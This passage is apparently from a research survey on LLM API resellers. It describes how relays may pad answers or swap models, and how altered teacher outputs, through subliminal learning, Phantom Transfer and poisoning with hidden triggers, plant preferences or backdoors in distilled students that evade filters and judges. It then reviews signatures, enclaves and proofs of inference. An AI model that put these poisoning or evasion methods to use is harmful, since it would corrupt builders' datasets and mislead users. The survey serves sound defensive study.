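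Wu and colleagues did see a different irregularity in the first round, when four relays returned 30 tool calls although the request had forbidden tools. R11 returned 24 of them, and the official services returned none. The calls were to a dummy tool that the researchers had declared themselves. A relay could have caused this by dropping or mistranslating the instruction. There were no such calls in the second round.

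This evidence does not cover edits to ordinary prose, which matter to most dataset builders. Liu and colleagues examined commands, and Wu and colleagues examined code and the correctness of short answers. Neither study would have detected a relay that inserted a favorable remark about a company into one reply in fifty. How often relays edit text this way is unknown.

### Padded answers

A relay that charges by the token earns more from longer answers if it sells each token for more than it pays. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that services were padding their output. Its audit asks a service each of 20 questions twice, once as written and once with a request for a longer answer. The second answer is normally much longer, but the request adds little if something has already lengthened the first.

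The audit worked well on four open models that the team had padded itself. It raised a false alarm in fewer than 2 percent of trials on average, even when the model had a harmless system prompt, though the rate reached 7.3 percent for one combination of model and prompt. The team then audited 15 commercial services that sold GPT models, and seven failed.

That result is much weaker evidence than the tests on open models. Six of the seven services that failed scored 3, the lowest failing score, and the seventh scored 4. All four services that sold the old GPT-4o-mini scored 0, while seven of the 11 that sold newer models failed. The paper reports no scores for OpenAI's own service, so the newer models may just react less to a request for length. That would not explain why one service's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 and another's scored 0. Chen and colleagues accept that a failure does not prove deliberate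 padding.

Their controlled experiments are more useful for judging how padding would affect a dataset. Every method they tried made the average answer at least ten times as long, yet accuracy on science questions fell by only about two percentage points on average. GPT-5.6, as the judge, rated 97 percent of replies from the two least conspicuous methods as natural, compared with 98.5 percent of normal replies. A builder who discarded wrong or strange-looking answers would therefore keep nearly all of the padded ones.

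The student would then learn the padding along with the answers. If nine-tenths of each answer is filler, nine-tenths of the terms in the training loss train the student to reproduce filler. If answer length is limited, the padding can also push the conclusion past the cut-off. Tenfold padding would also remove most of the discount. The 100,000-example job that costs $275 at a tenth of the official price would cost $2,525, nearly the $2,750 the developer would have charged for normal answers.

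A careful builder would probably notice answers that were ten times too long, but not ones that were 20 percent too long. Comparing their lengths with those of a few hundred official answers to the same prompts is a cheap way to check. The comparison can also reveal shortened answers, which a relay has a reason to produce if it pays for each token upstream and charges a flat fee.

### Who made the change?

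Even clear evidence of tampering does not show who did it. In an example Crosley takes from Liu and colleagues, a customer buys from a Taobao shop, which gets its access from a larger reseller, which goes through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. The customer configures only the first router and cannot see the rest of the route, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

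The shop may not know the route either. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and strangers soon built them into working resale chains. About two billion tokens passed through the decoys, including those from 440 sessions of customers' coding agents. The customers did not know that a research team was handling their traffic, and presumably at least some of the resellers in between did not know either. A criminal running such a server could have edited the replies, and customers would have blamed the shop.

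Shared suppliers also make it hard to count the culprits. Three of the relays in the October tests reported exactly 4,224 extra cached tokens on the same question, and a fourth reported 4,216. Four operators are unlikely to have independently written prompts of almost the same length. They more likely bought from one supplier or ran the same program, in which case the extra tokens at all four relays have a single cause.

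The customer's own software can also alter a prompt. Schmalbach reports in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* that Anthropic's coding program changes the date line in its instructions when it sends requests to certain unofficial addresses. Someone comparing recorded prompts could mistake this change for tampering by a relay.

The developer might also alter the model's replies to deter copying, as US agencies have advised. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested such defences. It had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 10,000 prompts, degraded the answers in nine different ways, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each version. The table shows four of these methods. The last column gives the maths score that an honest customer of the degraded service would get.

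| Change to the teacher's answers | Student, maths (%) | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Degraded service, maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 8.20 | 78 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 8.41 | 72 |
| Deliberate errors in 30% of answers | 66.6 | 7.63 | 60 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 7.74 | 13 |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 8.10 | 68 |

Removing the reasoning was the only method that seriously harmed the student model, and it also made the service nearly useless for honest customers who needed mathematics. These results suggest that a developer would gain little from the other methods. However, the results come from one teacher and one student of the same family, and Jiang tested the defences himself without showing that any developer uses them.

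In the row with deliberate errors, nearly a third of the training answers were wrong, yet the student's maths score fell by only about one point. A dataset builder who judged the data by the student's benchmark results would have had no reason to suspect anything, and would have published thousands of false answers under the teacher's name.

A signature from the developer could show whether the reply had changed after leaving the developer's servers, although Luo and colleagues note that an honest relay's reformatting would break a signature over the whole reply. Without a signature, the builder can send the same prompts to the developer from their own account. If the oddity also appears in the direct replies, the relay did not cause it. If the direct replies are normal, suspicion falls on the relay, but a supplier further up the chain could also be responsible, and so could the developer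 if it degrades replies only on accounts it suspects of copying.

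## How altered outputs pass a trait to the trained model

A reseller's changes would matter most if they gave the student a lasting preference that the builder never chose. For that to happen, the reseller has to shift the teacher's answers in a particular direction, the shift has to remain after the builder cleans the data, and the student has to learn the preference and show it in unrelated conversations.

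Suppose that, in each of the builder's 100,000 requests, a relay inserts a hidden instruction to admire a particular country. The builder deletes every answer that mentions the country and trains a student model on the rest. The student still names that country as its favourite. Researchers have produced this result in the laboratory, but under conditions more favourable to an attacker than a relay usually has.

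### Poisoned teachers and tampering resellers

An attacker could also try to corrupt the teacher by planting text in its training data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested whether the effects of such planted text spread to a student. They trained models on data with planted content, such as uniformly positive comments about Donald Trump, and then had the models answer ordinary questions. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the answers contained the planted content, although the attacks worked well when the researchers asked directly about the targeted topic.

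The poison rarely spreads because few questions touch on the topic. If a builder asks $N$ questions, a share $q$ of them concern the topic, and the teacher gives the planted response to a share $a$ of those, the expected number of poisoned rows is

$$N \times q \times a.$$

Liang and colleagues examined more than 4.3 million queries from public training sets and found that between 0.00 and 0.24 percent were relevant to the poison, depending on the topic and dataset. A set of 100,000 questions would therefore yield at most about 240 poisoned rows, even if the teacher gave the planted response to every relevant question. Poisoning the teacher more heavily doesn't raise this limit, because the attacker doesn't control $q$, the share of relevant queries. To get around the limit, the team hid the planted text inside unrelated training examples, so that the teacher would produce it in answers to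 unrelated questions.

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this result, but its attacker could sample questions from the task that the student would later learn. Nearly every question was therefore relevant, and $q$ in the formula was close to 1 for that task. The researchers added 25 poisoned examples to a teacher's training data, 0.25 percent of the total. The teacher then gave biased replies 69.4 percent of the time on the chosen task, and its student did so 76.9 percent of the time. In one version, a model that summarised product reviews also recommended an invented shop.

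A reseller receives every question before it returns an answer, so it isn't bound by $q$. It can add the same instruction to every question or only to those that suit its purpose, and it doesn't need access to the developer's training data. Some relays already appear to prepend thousands of tokens of instructions to their customers' requests, though there is no evidence that anyone wrote them to plant a trait.

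### A preference carried by numbers

An answer that recommends an invented shop is easy to find and delete, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a trait can also pass through data that never mentions it. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026), experimenters tell a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, the answer is often "cat".

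Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, they found it for only a few animals, including cats and pandas. The effect also depended on the teacher and student having the same weights before either acquired the trait. A Qwen student trained on numbers from GPT-4o acquired almost none of the trait.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compares students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. A student with the same Qwen base named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. A different base therefore greatly weakens the effect but does not remove it.

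Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect transfer when the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student. A simplified version starts with shared weights $\theta_0$ and a teacher whose weights are $\theta_0 + \varepsilon a$, where $\varepsilon a$ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the model's outputs respond to its weights. On the training prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J a$. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

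$$\Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\, J^{\top} J a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\, \lVert J a \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different base model, because its $J$ is different and the direction $a$ has no particular meaning in its weights.

Even when the teacher and student share a base model, the student may acquire a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities and animals, then checked 30 possible answers in each category. In 75.3 percent of 900 tests, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase its student's preference for green more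 than for emerald. An attacker who wanted the student to favour one company might therefore promote a competitor instead, and a builder who tested only for the suspected preference could miss what the student had learned.

### Ordinary answers and unrelated models

Few builders request lists of random numbers, and a builder who pays for GPT or Claude usually can't train a student from the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a trait can pass to the student without either condition. Its setup is also close to what a relay could do, since the only change to the teacher was a hidden system prompt.

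The prompts came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions such as explaining a term or rewriting a sentence. A hidden system prompt instructed the teacher model to write with a positive attitude toward one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The visible request also included an instruction to keep answers short. Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1 each wrote one collection of answers for each target.

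The team then removed overt signs of the target, using about 100 text patterns per target to catch direct and indirect references, such as "Parliament" for the UK. They gave GPT-5.1-mini the target and an explanation of the attack, and had it rate every remaining answer three times. They discarded an answer if any rating indicated even slight favourable sentiment. The answers that passed looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

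The four students trained on the results were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. The team asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, religion or leader, and counted how often it named the target. After training on Gemma's answers, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80 percent of the time and Catholicism 64 percent. Students trained on clean answers stayed near zero. Nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target worked. One exception was GPT-4.1 as a teacher for Stalin, perhaps because the model would not adopt that attitude.

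Success varied widely and unpredictably with other student models. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96 percent of its answers but Catholicism in only 12 percent, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in 6 percent and Catholicism in 38 percent. In a further trial with 30 public figures, the attack shifted more preferences in larger Gemma students than in smaller ones. An attacker could therefore expect some effect on an unknown student but couldn't rely on a strong effect.

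Filtering would also be harder for a relay than it was for Draganov and colleagues, who could discard any answer that revealed the target. A relay's customer expects an answer to every question, so the relay would have to either regenerate a revealing answer until it got a subtler one, which costs money, or return an unaltered answer and accept that a smaller share of the dataset carries the trait.

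### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 defences that work on the data. One was only a control, which removed 10 percent of the rows at random. Two looked for unusual word frequencies, and two used GPT-5.1-mini as a judge. In each pair, one version used no specific information about the attack, and the other used information that no real builder would have. A sixth defence had another model paraphrase every answer.

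The other five detection methods were tested on a smaller set of attacks. Four of them (activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest) turn each row into a list of numbers and look for outliers or separate groups. The fifth was a classifier trained on poisoned rows from the same four targets.

None of the word-frequency checks or judges flagged more than 6 percent of the poisoned rows, about the same as their false alarm rates on clean data. The table shows how often student models named the exact target after training on Gemma's answers.

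| Student | Target | 10% removed at random | Fully informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | UK | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
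| GPT-4.1 mini | UK | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The team also kept a broader count that accepts related answers, such as Christianity for Catholicism. If both counts came from the same replies, the broader count could never be lower than the exact one, but for some students it was up to 16 points lower.

Paraphrasing cut the average rate of exact mentions from 57 to 39 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 60 to 33 percent for GPT-4.1 mini, which is more than the marginal effect Draganov and colleagues describe. But a builder who paraphrased the data would still have a student model with a strong preference for something the data never mentions. The trained classifier completely stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini but failed against the other three attacks.

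The informed judge's weak performance is not very surprising, because the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, had already helped to build the datasets by removing every answer in which it detected favourable sentiment. As a defence, it was searching data from which it had already removed most of what it could recognise. Feng and colleagues also tried a different judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on the Catholicism data. About one row in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", and Gemini rejected about half of the sampled rows with such words, compared with 2 percent of the others. In one training setup, students trained on a Gemini-filtered version of the data named Catholicism about half as often. A relay's operator could filter with several models, but wouldn't know which one the builder planned to use.

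Testing the student after training worked better than filtering in one respect. GPT-5 judged students' replies to questions about their preferences and flagged something odd in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30 percent of tests of a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing program, barely distinguished the attacked students from the clean model.

Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed a backdoor, a trait that appears only when the user's message contains a trigger. A mix of 25,000 poisoned rows and 25,000 clean ones had trained the student to favour Catholicism when a message mentioned Reagan.

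### Traces in the whole dataset

A model's liking for Britain can affect its word choice even in an answer about party supplies. One row that the informed judge removed from the UK data listed "bin liners", where an American would have written "trash bags". Most traces are fainter, but they add up over thousands of rows. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* (2026) distinguishes signals that a human reader could find in the text from ones that affect only another model. Transfer through number sequences seems to depend mostly on signals that affect only a model. The results on wording suggest that Phantom Transfer depends at least partly on signals that a human could find, which would explain why it works between unrelated models.

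If so, a builder may do better to examine the dataset as a whole than to judge it row by row. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, turned each answer $a_i$ into a list of numbers $\phi(a_i)$ that represents its meaning. They subtracted the corresponding numbers for a clean answer $c_i$ to the same question, then averaged over all $n$ rows:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\phi(a_i) - \phi(c_i)\bigr).$$

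They then looked up the 20 topics closest to this average in a general vocabulary. When the clean answers came from the same model as the poisoned ones, at least one of the 20 topics was related to the hidden target in 97 percent of cases, with a false positive rate of 7 percent. With clean answers from other models, the rates were 57 and 11 percent. The method often found the general subject, such as religion, rather than the exact target, and it can't distinguish praise from criticism.

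A builder who can buy answers from the official model would have the better kind of reference. But Jürß and Liò tested only datasets in which every row carried the bias. Because $\Phi$ is an average, altering only a fifth of the rows would make the signal about a fifth as large, and it could then be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences in style.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover the hidden instruction itself. Suppose the teacher wrote its answers under an instruction $s^*$. If an auditor runs the same model under some other instruction $s$, the average loss on those answers is

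$$L(s) = H(s^*) + D\bigl(s^* \,\Vert\, s\bigr).$$

$H(s^*)$ is the randomness in the teacher's answers and doesn't depend on $s$. $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answers expected under $s$ are from those expected under $s^*$. It is zero when the two instructions are the same and, under mild conditions, positive otherwise. So in principle, the true instruction fits the data better than any other.

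SALVE is a method for recovering the instruction behind a dataset. Because there are too many possible instructions to try them all, it first learns a list of numbers that has the same effect as an instruction, then uses the model to put it into words. It builds the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that make the dataset most probable. On number sequences, SALVE identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs, while a language model that tried to infer the instruction from examples and scores failed in all 20. SALVE needs the weights of the model it runs on, so a builder could use the student's base model but not Claude or GPT. Most of the tests used the same model as teacher and student. With preference data and unrelated students, SALVE was less reliable but still recovered useful descriptions in many cases.

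### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains two small matrices whose product it adds to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The rank $r$ sets the size of the two matrices, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts about 65,500.

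Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number sequences and found that the trait was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and high ranks, and absent under full fine-tuning. The trait also depended on the system prompt. A student that had learned to prefer wolves named them 50.4 percent of the time with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, this fell to 12.9 percent, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 percent.

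In November 2026, Feng and colleagues showed that part of this pattern came from using one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the trait was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats 87 percent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time. But with 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait strongly. In a separate run on a million examples, a fully fine-tuned student acquired a preference for owls, naming them 86 percent of the time.

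Two other papers also found transfer without LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples produced no transfer with AdamW, a common training algorithm, but some with plain gradient descent. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully fine-tuned students generated cats more often than the original model did. LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce, but the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is overstated.

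The dispute matters less for a small builder than it might seem, because LoRA is a common way to train a student cheaply. Phantom Transfer also depends less on LoRA than the number experiments do. When Feng and colleagues trained a small Gemma student on the Catholicism data, 54 percent of its answers named Catholicism after rank-8 LoRA training, compared with 14 percent after full fine-tuning.

The reported figures are probably higher than a builder would see by accident, because they come from the learning rate at which the trait was strongest. A builder would normally choose the rate at which the model best predicts unseen examples. When the researchers did that, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but those for owls and dogs hardly did.

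Findings also differ on whether keeping a student close to its original state prevents transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that penalising early drift from the base model greatly reduced the trait while keeping most of the intended learning. Feng and colleagues found that several kinds of penalty strengthened the trait. They chose the penalty strength that gave the most transfer and mostly penalised changes to the weights, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a builder can't assume that limiting how far the student changes will prevent transfer.

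### More rows, clearer traits

A builder who trains a trial student on 1,000 rows and finds nothing odd may still see a trait appear when training on a much larger dataset. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a preference for one of 16 animals, collected data from them that never mentioned that animal, and compared each student with one trained by a neutral teacher. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal gained more than every alternative for only two of the 16 animals. With 40,000, it did so for 14. At small scales, a teacher that preferred tigers might produce a student that preferred lions.

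Adding new examples strengthened the trait more than repeating old ones did. When the team kept the total at 60,000 rows and increased only the number of distinct rows, the trait became clearer. Feng and colleagues also found that, after 40 passes over 10,000 examples, students at higher ranks still had a weaker preference than students that had seen 25,800 different examples twice.

Dong and colleagues also instructed a teacher to be evil and had it produce only numbers. Students then answered 300 open questions, and language models judged the replies. The share of unsafe replies was 2.0 percent for the control student, 10.7 percent after training on 10,000 examples, 23.0 percent after 20,000 and 33.7 percent after 40,000. Human judges gave similar figures. How often the student began its reply to a harmful request with a refusal hardly changed, so a standard refusal test might have missed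 the problem.

Another of their experiments is relevant to relays that disguise a cheap model. The team told a Qwen teacher to identify itself as a different model, removed every name from its output, and trained a Gemma student on the rest. After training on 100,000 examples from a teacher told to call itself GPT, a student ranked GPT first when asked about its own identity. If a reseller tells a substitute model to call itself Claude, a student might also learn to call itself Claude, even if the builder deletes every mention of the name. This is an inference, because the experiment used restricted data and no relay.

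### When a fifth of the dataset is altered

Most of these experiments altered every row. A builder who uses several suppliers would have a more diluted dataset. Suppose a relay supplies 40,000 of the 100,000 rows and alters half of them. The altered share is

$$0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.20,$$

or 20,000 rows.

Phantom Transfer's success depends more on the percentage of altered rows than on their number. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned rows mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, and both mixtures are 40 percent poisoned. The backdoor dataset was 50 percent poisoned, and the datasets behind the main success rates were 100 percent poisoned. The relay in this example alters only 20 percent of rows, so the 80 percent success rate for Reagan is a poor guide to what it could achieve. Feng and colleagues also found that adding clean answers weakened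 the attack, and Hu and colleagues saw the same with number sequences. The effect would probably be weaker at 20 percent than at 40, but these results aren't enough to estimate reliably how much weaker.

The effect also depends on how open-ended the questions are. Draganov and colleagues sorted the Alpaca questions by how many different good answers each one allows. After training on a fully poisoned set of 5,000 of the most open-ended questions, such as requests for a story, the student named the target more than half the time. With 5,000 moderately open questions, it did so less than 20 percent of the time. A request for a poem gives more room for a hidden attitude than the builder's question about autumn leaves. A relay that reads every question could use its 20,000 alterations on the open-ended ones.

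A relay could also alter a small share of the whole dataset but a large share of the answers on one subject. If 500 of the 100,000 questions ask for product recommendations, it could alter all 500 answers and change only 0.5 percent of the dataset. In Chaudhari and colleagues' experiment, the student learned from a teacher that gave biased replies about 69 percent of the time on one task, and perplexity filters, bias detectors and language-model judges all failed to stop it. A student would probably learn a planted recommendation from 500 consistent examples, but this is an inference, and the attack in that experiment put visible text in the answers. A builder who read the 500 rows together would have a good chance of noticing the same shop in all of them.

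Other kinds of attack may need even less altered data. Draganov and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Souly and colleagues, in which a small and nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to plant a backdoor, whatever their share of the data. A builder therefore can't treat 20 percent, or even 2 percent, as safe in general. Dilution protects well against a faint attitude spread over the whole dataset, but much less well against a specific response to a specific trigger.

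### A substitute related to the student

A reseller could also pass on a trait unintentionally. A builder might order answers from GPT-4o-mini to train a student from Qwen2.5-7B. The two models have different bases, so any subliminal transfer would normally be weak. But in Zhang and colleagues' audit, one endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B. If that match was right, a builder who used the endpoint to train this student would unknowingly have had a teacher and a student with the same base.

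Such a substitution could turn weak transfer into strong transfer, as in Feng and colleagues' comparison of Qwen and Llama students. The substitute would still need a trait to pass on. A plain copy of the student's base has none, but a fine-tuned version might, and so might a plain copy if the relay adds instructions to its prompt. The risk is inferred from laboratory results and from audits that found open models served under proprietary names. It is also limited to certain combinations of substitute and student, because cheap substitutes come from several families and builders choose from many base models.

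The builder would have trouble recognising such a transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports that fine-tuning can shift a model's preferences even when the teacher has no special trait. A student that starts to prefer owls after training on a relay's data may have learned this from the teacher, or the fine-tuning itself may have shifted its preferences. To tell which happened, the builder would need to train a second student with the same base and settings on clean answers to the same questions.

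### Looking for a real case

A search of arXiv found no documented case of anyone poisoning a training dataset through a reseller. The search did not cover news reports or web forums, so such a case may exist. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing companies that run models for others, lists altered replies that poison a customer's data only as a possible attack.

Most resellers have little reason to plant a preference in the outputs they sell. Swapping the model or inflating the token count earns money at once, whereas a planted preference benefits the reseller only if the builder finishes training the student model and many people use it. The reseller would seldom know how likely that was. Someone with a political aim or a product to promote has a better motive, and could run a cheap relay at a loss or break into an existing one.

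The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. Few builders admit to using relays, and a successful attack of this kind would leave data that looks normal. To confirm an attack, an investigator would need the stored rows, clean answers from the named model, and a control student model trained on those answers. A builder who used a relay because the developer would not sell to them would have only the stored rows.

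## Binding a reply to the model that wrote it

A builder who has only the stored rows would need evidence attached to each one. For the question about autumn leaves, that evidence would have to show that the named model ran ($v' = v$), that it received the builder's exact prompt and settings ($p' = p$ and $\theta' = \theta$), and that its exact answer reached the builder ($u' = \tilde{u}$). Ideally, it would also convince a stranger who downloads the dataset two years later. Even a direct connection to the developer doesn't provide evidence of that kind, because TLS protects messages in transit but leaves the builder with no proof of them to show others.

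### A signature from the developer

The developer could sign each reply with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could then check the signature. Luo and colleagues built such a scheme, called sign-c. They modelled it on DKIM, which mail servers use to sign messages so that recipients can detect changes made in transit.

A small program beside the customer's software signs each outgoing request. A gateway at the developer checks that signature, passes the request to the model and signs

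$$b = \langle s, t, H(\kappa(q)), H(\kappa(c)) \rangle.$$

Here $s$ is the session, $t$ the turn, $q$ the request, and $c$ the part of the reply that a software agent would act on. $H$ is a hash, a short digest that changes if its input changes. $\kappa$ first puts the content into a standard form, so a relay can reorder fields or change the spacing without breaking the signature. The customer's program recomputes $b$ from what it sent and received, and rejects the reply if the result doesn't match.

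A dishonest relay would remove the signature, so the customer's program needs a record beforehand of whether the developer signs its replies and which key it uses. The program can fetch this information from the developer's own website or come with it installed. If the relay supplies the program, the protection fails, because the relay could build in its own key.

Signing and encryption together added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to requests that took 17.8 seconds. The scheme rejected every altered reply and none of 694 genuine ones. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing on one relay program, but not reassembling replies from a stream or converting them between developers' formats, which relays commonly do.

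The bigger problem for a dataset builder is that $c$ contains only tool calls and the reason the model stopped. A relay could rewrite the whole paragraph about leaf pigments and the signature would still be valid. Luo and colleagues left prose out because signing it caused false rejections whenever a relay reformatted the reply. A standard form that kept the answer's characters and ignored the formatting around them might work for datasets, but they didn't test one.

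The signature also leaves out the fields that identify the model. The customer's program tells models apart by their keys, so a developer would need a separate key for each model. If Opus and Haiku shared a key, a relay could send an Opus request to Haiku and return a validly signed reply, unless the request hash covered the model name.

Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This objection is good when the suspect is the company that runs the model, but weaker when the suspect is a reseller, because the developer gains nothing by vouching for a reseller's substitute.

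### A relay that its operator cannot read

Xie and colleagues prevent the relay's operator from reading or changing the text, without altering the developer's service. Their relay handles the text inside an enclave, a region of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or change. The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, which forwards every byte to an address fixed in its code. The operator still picks the account and bills for tokens, but sees only encrypted text and usage figures.

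Before sending a request, a program on the customer's computer asks for an attestation. The hardware signs a hash of the code in the enclave, together with a fresh random number and the certificate for the connection. The program compares the hash with one computed from the published source code and sends the request only if they match.

An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code can be trusted, so somebody has to read it. The trusted part is 851 lines long. In a small trial with ten planted faults, the coding agent Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The relay adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including 2.0 from the enclave, and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request.

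This relay passes the builder's request to the developer and returns the reply, both unchanged, so the operator can't add a prompt, edit an answer or swap the model name in the request. The builder still has to trust the developer to run the requested model. One of the prototype's three fixed destinations is OpenRouter, another intermediary, so on that route the guarantee covers only the path to and from OpenRouter. Xie and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware.

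The main gap for a dataset is that the protection covers only the live connection, so the builder can be confident in the rows but has no receipt to show anyone else. Xie and colleagues mention that a relay could add signed receipts.

### Running the model in attested hardware

Cai and colleagues propose putting the program that runs the model in a trusted execution environment, which combines a protected virtual machine on the main processor with a graphics card that supports the same protection. The attestation covers the operating system and the program, and the program checks a hash of the weights as it loads them.

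If the weights are public, anyone can compute the right hash. For a proprietary model, the hash only shows that the same name always refers to the same weights. A builder could still use it to check whether the teacher changed halfway through 100,000 rows, but not whether the teacher is the model the developer advertised.

On one H100 graphics card, the protection reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by about 15 percent with a single request and by 3 percent with 64 at once. With 64 requests, the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. These slowdowns are modest, but Cai and colleagues measured them on only one small model and one card.

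A reseller of Claude can't offer this, because it doesn't have the weights. The builder also has to trust the hardware maker. According to noze's company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its H100 protection, and the company that runs the model usually has physical access to the machine. Song adds that the approach requires particular graphics cards and doesn't work on chips such as Google's TPUs.

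### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of inference can tie a reply to a model without trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that commits it to one set of weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that those weights produce that reply from the customer's request. The customer can check the proof without the weights.

The time needed to prove a model's computation has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites earlier systems that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves all 4,096 tokens of a sequence from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. At public rental prices for such cards, proving a request of that length costs 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

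At 1,500 tokens per example, the cost for the builder's dataset would be about $2,300 if it scaled with length, and one card would need 39 days. Each 4,096-token proof is 134.8 MiB, so 100,000 proofs of that size would fill about 14 terabytes. It would be more sensible for a builder to ask for proofs of a random sample.

*Sable* works only for open-weight models in practice, because its proofs leak information and about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights. The provider must also run a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most probable next token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3 percent of positions. The builder would therefore get a slightly different teacher, though the provider would disclose the change.

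Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving which model wrote a reply without revealing the model's weights. The paper cites secret model substitution by routing services as one reason for the work. The prototype proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, but not from Claude. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks a single token after a window of 1,024. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. It also accepts replies that have been cut short, which matters for resold data because a relay can save money by truncating them.

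Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. The paper *Maverick* (2026) reports 58.8 seconds to prove one token and about 21 seconds to verify it. Batches are more efficient. Solberg's figure of 111 tokens per second for batches of 24 windows works out to about nine seconds per window.

Methods that need less computation check less or give the customer more to do. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to the whole computation but reveals only the values along a path through the network. Its proofs take milliseconds to make and check. In *Maverick*, the customer's computer sends the large multiplications to the server and checks the results itself. The customer's computer needs 3.3 GB of stored data for a model whose weights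 take up about 400 GB, and the server does no extra work.

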